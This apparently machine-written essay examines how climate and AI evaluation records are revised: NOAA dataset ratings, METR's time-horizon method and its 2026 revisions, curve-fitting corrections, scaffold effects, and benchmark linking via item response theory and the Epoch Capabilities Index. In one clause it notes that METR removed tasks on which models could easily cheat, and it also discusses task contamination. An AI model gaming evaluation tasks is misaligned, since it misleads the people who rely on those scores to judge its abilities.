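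After its first research grant, a dataset took an average of about 60 months to reach initial operational status on the scale and 84 months to reach full status. Baggeroer and colleagues report that some NOAA scientists did not understand the process or did not accept that they needed it. Baggeroer and colleagues recommended just two levels, research and operational.

In its reply, NOAA (2019) describes work already under way to merge the two operational stages. It refuses to write a new peer review handbook or to combine its data procedures into one document. NOAA also says that it records every change to the algorithm behind a Climate Data Record, cites the research that justifies the change, and adds a plain-language explanation.

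The ratings measure how well NOAA documents and maintains a dataset, not whether its numbers are right. In early 2015 NOAA's official operational ocean record was still the old version, which had a cooling bias, while the more accurate version was waiting for release. An AI benchmark could likewise have excellent documentation and a faulty answer key.

### Does openness preserve trust?

Scientists sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read a fact or a short news text about a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment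 ran on the BBC News website.

Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty, while numerical ranges did little or no harm. Vague warnings may reduce trust more because readers can't tell whether the figure might be off by 1% or by half. This is a reason for NOAA to publish "0.116, plus or minus 0.067" rather than a general remark that the trend is uncertain.

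Disagreement between experts seems to do more damage than reporting error ranges or probabilities. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none in the studies it covered, while reports of scientists disagreeing often had negative effects. In the satellite temperature record, however, disagreement between UAH and RSS was useful because it exposed errors that neither team's error bars had covered.

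These experiments are weak evidence about hostile audiences. Most participants had no stake in the number and read one short message, whereas Smith's committee pursued NOAA for more than a year and could demand its emails. A participant who doubts global warming also differs from a blogger or politician who has publicly committed to one side. And an error range stated in advance differs from a revision, from which readers learn that the earlier number was wrong.

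The real disputes can't fill this gap, because nobody knows how they would have gone under different conditions. CRU withheld its station list and NOAA published its data, but opponents accused both of manipulation. NOAA might have faced worse accusations if it had withheld the data, but two cases with different scientists, critics and politics can't show how much its openness helped.

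## Can an AI evaluation be revised without breaking its record over time?

NOAA's 2015 revision hardly changed the long-term warming trend but more than doubled the trend for one recent period. METR's January 2026 revision of its AI time horizons had a similar effect. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, while the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR ran several models under both the old and new conditions, so outsiders can trace part of the difference to its causes.

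### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR gives AI models software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them under timed conditions. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model attempts every task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

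For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

$$p = \sigma\big(b(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon. The slope *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function *σ* turns any number into a probability. On a task of length *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *σ*(0) is one half, so *h* is the length at which the model should succeed half the time.

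The same formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. On a 30-minute task, its odds of success are 2 to 1, or 67%. On a two-hour task, they are 1 to 2, or 33%. On a 15-minute task, they are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the slope were 0.5, the model would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than 4 minutes, although its 50% time horizon would still be an hour.

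METR chooses the *h* and *b* that make the model's actual results most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get an error range, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve each time.

METR's original paper (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others, 2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

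### The January 2026 revision

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package.

METR removed 15 tasks and added 73. It altered 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the task definition in 27 cases, the estimate of human time in 13, and both in 13. It left the other 102 unchanged. METR generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat on them.

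The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error range for the strongest models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in its record. Seven of the results, in minutes:

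| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR points out that the new estimates generally fall within the old error ranges. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose old range was 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, is an exception. The ranges are a lenient test because they show how far an estimate could move if METR replaced every task. METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, so the estimates should have moved less.

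### Did the tasks or the software change o3's time horizon?

METR ran o3 in all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The time horizons, in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Together, the two changes took the time horizon from 94 to 119 minutes, but the effect attributed to each depends on which is made first. An analyst who changes the tasks first would conclude that the software hardly mattered, while one who changes the software first would conclude that it lowered the time horizon by 16 minutes and that the new tasks then added 41.

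Chance may explain some of this, because each of the four estimates has a wide error range. But METR also compared the scores task by task, a more sensitive test, and found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold helped them perform slightly better.

Other models responded differently to the same change of software. These are their time horizons on the old tasks, again in minutes:

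| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The change in o3's result between Vivaria and Inspect could not be used to convert the other models' estimates. Applying o3's 17% reduction to Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon would give 101 minutes, but the estimate from Inspect was 164. Satellite teams can often estimate a constant offset from the period when two satellites overlap and subtract it, but even they could not do this for NOAA-14 and NOAA-15. METR avoided the problem by rerunning models instead of adjusting their old results.

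METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the January changes. It ran three models on the new tasks in both programs, and each model's time horizon differed by at most 3 minutes between the two, which supports this conclusion. GPT-4o's time horizon is so short, though, that its drop from 6 minutes to 5 is a sizeable relative change. None of the three models is newer than o3, so the evidence is weaker for the most recent models in the trend.

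### Models that METR did not rerun

METR skipped some models because they were far behind the best models when they came out. Others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

METR therefore kept the old estimates for those three in its trend since 2019 and used new ones for later models. A footnote describes two further exceptions, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, which METR had tested on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the models. The combined trend mixes results from old tasks in Vivaria, new tasks in Vivaria and new tasks in Inspect.

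The stitched trend has a doubling time of 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 before the revision. This close match is weak evidence that the revision did not change the long-run trend, because the three oldest estimates are identical in both versions and strongly affect the slope, since they come from the start of the period. METR also found that the models fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

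The new tasks lowered GPT-4's measured time horizon. If they would also have lowered GPT-3's, the stitched line starts too high and understates long-run growth. GPT-2 is less of a concern. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a later note for METR that it matters little whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope comes out about the same.

#### What can an evaluator recalculate without the model?

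A retired model can't be run on new or rewritten tasks, but evaluators can make other revisions to its scores using saved data. If an evaluator removes a faulty task, anyone with the results for each task can recalculate the old scores without it. If METR changes its estimate of how long a task takes humans, it can use the same passes and failures to refit the curve relating success rate to task length. If an evaluator corrects an answer key, it needs the model's saved answers to regrade them.

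METR's two suites share 115 tasks with the same definition (102 unchanged tasks and 13 that got only a new human time). The stored results on those tasks would let METR compare all 33 models using the same human times. This would be a good check on whether the removed and rewritten tasks had distorted the older estimates. It would be much less informative about the strongest models, because the old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

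Epoch AI's FrontierMath, the benchmark in the dispute over o3, has also changed. With stored results for each problem, an evaluator can adjust an old score for a change in the problem set, but not for Epoch AI's later increase in the token limit, because a run that stopped at 100,000 tokens doesn't show what the model would have done with more. An older model has to be rerun with the higher limit before its score is comparable.

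Epoch AI labels the page for the first version of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, "v1, old". METR likewise shows its original and revised time horizons as separate versions. The labels help readers avoid treating the versions as one series, but they don't make the versions comparable.

### Did AI progress speed up?

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, which understates the change because the growth rate is inversely proportional to doubling time. The estimated growth rate rose by 26% (165/131 = 1.26). Over a year, the old trend multiplies the time horizon by 4.6 and the new one by 6.9.

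Two models account for most of this difference. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about two years after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Its time horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the old estimates (5.1 doublings) and 89 times as long on the new ones (6.5 doublings). Nearly 90% of the extra 1.4 doublings of apparent progress comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, and the rest comes from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

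Time horizon estimates for models like GPT-4 may be unusually easy to shift. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Both GPT-4 estimates fall in this range, where a small change in measured ability can produce a large change in time horizon.

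Fithian's result also complicates the idea of a steady doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress across a model series could therefore appear to speed up in the easier range and then slow down, even if the models' underlying ability grew at a constant rate.

METR says the trend differs slightly probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify a small change in what the time horizon measures. Task choice can matter far more than it did here. According to the same METR note by one of the original authors, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks.

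The error range for the doubling time was 129 to 211 days before the revision and 107 to 161 days after it. The overlap doesn't settle whether the revision changed the trend. Like the ranges for individual time horizons, both ranges allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks and models are the same in both versions.

#### How commentators read the revision

The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* says that faster estimated progress is the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. It puts current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's old tasks had already given a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is tenfold a year, and the new tasks gave 89 days, or about 17-fold. A speed-up was therefore visible before the revision, and the revision made it look larger. Both doubling times rest on about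 two years of models, and METR gives no error range for either.

METR measured the same period again with a different set of tasks, so the revision contains very little new information about AI itself. Opus 4.5 could do the same work in February 2026 as in December 2025, and GPT-4 had not become weaker.

The choice of version still matters for forecasts, so forecasters need to say which one they used. A one-year extrapolation from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 gives a time horizon of about 22 hours with the old estimate and the old trend since 2023, and about 37 hours with the new estimate and trend.

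The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, started from the slower long-run trend when she predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

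Old figures also remain published once an evaluation is revised. After the January update, the FAQ on METR's time horizon page still listed GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is close to the old estimate of 138 minutes. The new estimate was 214 minutes.

### A mistake in the curve fitting

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error that had affected both versions of its time horizons. According to METR, its code had included a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties to stop a curve from following random noise, but this one made every curve shallower than the results justified.

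The effect depended on how strong the model was. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the long end of the suite, where few results constrain it. The penalty makes the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer time horizon. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, the same penalty shortens the time horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated both the newest models' time horizons and the growth from earlier models.

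The correction reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR could apply it to withdrawn models too, because only the calculation had changed. The correction probably had little effect on the trend, because a 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, and the January estimates put Opus 4.5 more than six doublings ahead of GPT-4.

#### Other reasonable ways to draw the curve

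The corrected curve still assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task, but real models occasionally do. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which again lengthens the 50% time horizon.

METR demonstrated this by taking Opus 4.6's results, replacing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, and refitting the curve. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. The 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

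METR then tried several other methods, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and a rolling average with no assumed shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, and the best was a version of the usual curve that gives all models the same slope. METR has good reason to consider that method, but adopting it would mean revising the whole record again.

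### How much do a few tasks matter?

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a company could train on them, deliberately or by accident. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also generally good at this kind of optimisation work. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a result.

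*How to game the METR plot* makes the same point about earlier results, noting that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most. One or two extra successes there could noticeably lengthen a time horizon. The post also argues that most of these tasks were cybersecurity and machine learning problems, which AI companies train their models to solve. If so, a rising time horizon may reflect training on similar work and be weaker evidence of progress on other kinds. Keeping the tasks private doesn't prevent this, because a company can train on the same type of problem without seeing METR's tasks.

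#### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their listed times, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest.

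In one test, METR capped every task at 8 hours, which reduced recent models' time horizons by 10–15%. It also added more noise to the task lengths and extrapolated back to estimate the results with no noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, but METR warns against relying on that figure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that errors in the human baselines affect the trend much less than the time horizons themselves. It allowed for uncertain human times, failed human attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

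If every task takes a person twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles, but the ratios between models and the doubling time stay the same. The trend changes only if the error is larger for some models than for others, as it was in January, when the revision lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for later models.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The measured times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easier ones, and the doubling time could be wrong. One of METR's researchers raised a related concern in the note on METR's methods, that most long tasks have estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

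### The suite runs out of hard tasks

As models improved, METR's tasks became too easy to measure their abilities well. None of the tasks in the January suite takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos on 8 May 2026, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two models that can both do nearly everything in the suite may still differ greatly on longer work that it doesn't test.

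This limit also makes grading rules more important, as with the successes METR disallowed for GPT-5.4. When a model fails only a few long tasks, changing the verdict on one or two of them can change its time horizon by hours.

METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

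*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. A working week is close to the 37 hours that the January trend predicts for November 2026, and well above the 22 hours from the older version.

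The match gives the January trend some support, but METR has changed the tasks again, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If those estimates are too long by a factor of 1.7, the newest models would be at about 24 hours instead of 40, which is closer to the older forecast. Measured human times for a sample of the longest tasks, and results for models such as Opus 4.5 on both suites, would help show which forecast was better.

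The coverage has also confused the versions. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months, and the figure of about four months, for the period since 2023, first appeared in the January revision. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Comparing the new figure of 3.6 months with four would suggest that the trend had hardly changed since 2025, while comparing it with seven would suggest that progress had almost doubled in speed. Neither comparison is sound, because the figures come from different tasks and may cover different periods.

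## Can scores from different setups and benchmarks be put on one scale?

When METR changed its evaluation software, some models' time horizons rose and others fell, so it reran models instead of converting their old results. Because reruns cost money and nobody can rerun a withdrawn model, researchers also try to calculate what a model would have scored in another setup or on another benchmark. Converting a score from one unit to another should be the easiest case.

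### Perplexity per token and per word

To calculate perplexity, the measure of text prediction mentioned in section 1, an evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a surprise costs a lot. If *L* is the total loss over a text and *N* is the number of tokens,

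$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Some evaluators compute the average per word instead of per token.

Batzner and colleagues report perplexity per word and per token for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They write that the total loss is the same for both figures and only the denominator differs. If so, the ratio of the two figures' logarithms is the average number of tokens the model uses per word. For Llama-2-7B, that is ln 8.79 / ln 5.47, or about 1.28.

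| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

Both ratios are possible. Llama-2 has a smaller token vocabulary than OPT, so it should split words into more pieces. But 1.05 is low for encyclopedia articles full of unusual names, unless the evaluator counted punctuation marks as words.

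Batzner and colleagues don't give the token counts that would settle this. The per-token figures also come from scripts that researchers use to test compressed models, while the per-word figures come from logs of the EleutherAI harness. These programs can split a text into sections of different lengths, and a model predicts better when it sees more of the preceding text, so the total loss may have differed too. Counting the tokens would be a sensitive check. If Llama-2 really used 1.35 tokens per word, 5.47 would convert to 9.9 instead of 8.79, and something besides the denominator must differ between the two columns.

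The unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama-2's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word, because Llama-2 predicts smaller, easier pieces. Measuring perplexity per byte avoids this problem, since the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the model.

#### A yardstick for limits on AI

These details became more important in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

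*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model with the same total loss would have a loss per token of 0.95 instead of 0.90, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The tokenizer change would not explain the acceleration in 2026, almost two years after GPT-4o came out.

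Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports two of his objections. The first is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The second is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

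If every company measured loss on the same text and divided by bytes, the loss figures would be comparable, though a company that knew the text could train on it. Whatever the text or unit, loss would still not reflect reinforcement learning, because companies measure it before that stage, so converting it to another scale can't recover differences that reinforcement learning produces. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures give GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, while Anthropic's capability index puts them at 127 and 142.5.

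### Predicting a score in another setup

To convert a benchmark score from one setup to another, an evaluator needs at least one model that has run in both. Using shared models or tasks to put scores on one scale is called linking. The simplest method assumes that each model has a fixed strength, *a*, and that each setup makes the benchmark easier or harder by a fixed amount, *s*. If model *m* gets a proportion *p* of the tasks right in setup *k*,

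$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_m + s_k$$

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the method takes a few steps of arithmetic.

Suppose model A scores 60% in setup 1 and 70% in setup 2. Its odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) in setup 1 and 2.33 (70 to 30) in setup 2, so moving from setup 2 to setup 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5 / 2.33, or about 0.64. Model B has run only in setup 2, where it scored 75%, which is odds of 3. Its odds in setup 1 should be 3 × 0.64, or about 1.9, which is a score of about 66%.

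Subtracting A's 10-point difference would have given 65%, almost the same. The two methods differ more near 0% and 100%. For a model that scores 97% in setup 2, subtraction predicts 87% in setup 1 and the log-odds method predicts 95%. For a model that scores 5%, subtraction gives −5%, which is impossible, while the log-odds method gives 3%.

The prediction combines three measured scores, each with its own chance error. If each comes from 100 independent questions, the 95% range for B's score in setup 1 runs from 48% to 80%. Testing B directly on 100 questions in setup 1 would give a range of about 57% to 75%. With ten shared models instead of one, the predicted range shrinks to 54% to 76%, nearly as narrow as the direct test's. But evaluators rarely have that many shared models, and the calculation assumes changing the setup affects all models equally.

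### When a scaffold helps one model and hurts another

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are successive versions from the same company, so one might expect a new scaffold to affect them similarly. Batzner and colleagues list their scores on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing published research, in two scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
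| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Someone who used Opus 4.1's scores to convert between scaffolds would predict 34% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but it scored 44 points higher. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, but the difference is still about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Predicted scores therefore depend heavily on which shared model links the two scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.2% in Claude Code. Linking through Opus 4.1 gives it a predicted score of 70% in CORE-Agent, while linking through Opus 4.5 gives 26%. Averaging the two corrections gives 47%, but corrections that differ this much are a poor basis for predicting a third model's score.

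This pair may be an extreme case, since Hardy and colleagues estimated that model rankings on CORE-Bench Hard change fairly little between scaffolds.

Linking works better in an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official scores for two models in two scaffolds. Moving from Terminus-2 to Terminus-Kira raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 62.9% to 74.7%. Linking would therefore predict a rise from 68.5% to about 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it scored 74.8%. Chance could explain the 4-point miss, but another plausible cause is that the developers of Terminus-Kira had tuned it for Opus 4.6.

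#### How large are the interactions?

Several studies have tried to separate the scaffold's effect on scores from the model's. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) fits a statistical model to Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It finds that choosing the best scaffold raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from a coding benchmark, where the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

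As in the studies in section 2, these figures depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. Scaffold effects are a problem for linking only when they interact with the model, changing some models' odds of success more than others'. If a scaffold multiplied every model's odds by the same factor, linking would work perfectly, however large that factor was.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores on medical tasks into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. Repeated runs are essential because an interaction can't be distinguished from chance if each model runs only once in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Fail*, also call for crossed comparisons, in which several models run in several scaffolds, and for examining what happened during the runs.

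A public leaderboard is a poor substitute for testing every model with every scaffold. Teams choose which combinations to submit and tend to pair a scaffold with the models it suits, so the missing combinations would probably score lower than estimates based on the submitted ones.

A crossed comparison also shows how far to trust a prediction for a new model. Suppose ten shared models give corrections with the same average as model A's correction and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. By the formula for a single climate model in section 6, the error in applying the average correction to an eleventh model has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(1 + 1/10), or 0.52. Even if every score were exact, model B's predicted 66% would have a range of roughly 40% to 85%. Adding more shared models would barely narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes mostly from how much the correction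 differs between models. An evaluator who needs a more precise score for B in setup 1 has to run it there.

### Item response theory

Different benchmarks contain different questions, so linking them requires estimates of how hard the questions are. Educational testers solved a similar problem long ago, because pupils who sit an exam in different years answer different questions. Their method is item response theory. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

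$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is higher by 1, it is 73%.

Two models that each score 60% can have very different abilities if one answered harder questions. If the first model's questions have difficulty 0 and the second's have difficulty 2, the models' estimated abilities are 0.4 and 2.4, and the second model would be expected to score about 92% on the first model's questions. This comparison requires first putting both sets of questions on the same scale, using results from models that answered some of each.

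The method is most useful when models answer different questions. If they all answer the same ones, the estimated abilities are effectively identical to ordinary leaderboard measures, as Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) notes. An evaluator can also save money by using the method to pick the questions that reveal most about each model's ability, for example by skipping easy questions for strong models.

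METR's time horizon uses a similar curve, with task length in place of estimated difficulty. Many versions of item response theory also give each question its own slope. A question with a steep slope separates models whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few evaluators publish results for individual questions, so Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

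$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is the benchmark's slope, and *σ* is the S-shaped function from METR's formula. A computer searches for the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the published scores.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Easier benchmarks can also separate models that a harder one can't, such as GPT-2 and GPT-4, which would both score about 0% on FrontierMath.

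The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83% for the first GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

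The public index converts these capabilities to larger numbers. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. A few days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress.

#### How precise is the index?

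A benchmark measures capability most precisely for models that score near 50% on it. The slope of the curve relating score to capability is *αp*(1 − *p*) at a score of *p*, which is more than five times as steep at 50% as at 95%. A one-point error in a score therefore causes an error in estimated capability about five times as large at 95% as at 50%. This is a problem for the strongest models, which score close to 100% on most benchmarks.

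The index also mixes setups. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but takes many other scores from leaderboards and developers. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic published 65% on GPQA-Diamond and Epoch AI measured 55%. If the benchmark's slope were 2, that difference would correspond to about 0.2 on the original scale, or more than four months of progress at the frontier. Each model's capability is estimated from at least four benchmarks, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it if a developer's scores are consistently higher than independent ones.

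Formatting problems can also look like a lack of ability, because the formula can't separate the two. On GPQA-Diamond, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, worse than blind guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required form.

One way to check the index is to compare it with a measure it doesn't use. Ho and colleagues found that capability explains 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, which lies between METR's old and new estimates. This agreement suggests that both methods rank models by something similar. It is weaker evidence that either measures useful work correctly, because both rely heavily on software, mathematics and other tasks that are easy to grade.

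### What happens to old scores when data are added?

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can change old models' scores even if no one retests those models.

If even the best models score only 2% on a new mathematics benchmark, we can tell that it is hard but not how hard, because scores hardly change along the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When stronger models later score 40% or 60%, the estimated difficulty may fall. If it does, the older models' 2% is evidence of less capability than before, so their estimated capabilities fall slightly too.

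Fixing WinoGrande's values prevents the whole scale from shifting or stretching arbitrarily, but the models can still move relative to each other. The best models score near the top of WinoGrande, so it provides little direct information about them. Their positions depend on a chain of harder benchmarks, much as the later satellite temperatures depended on the join at NOAA-9.

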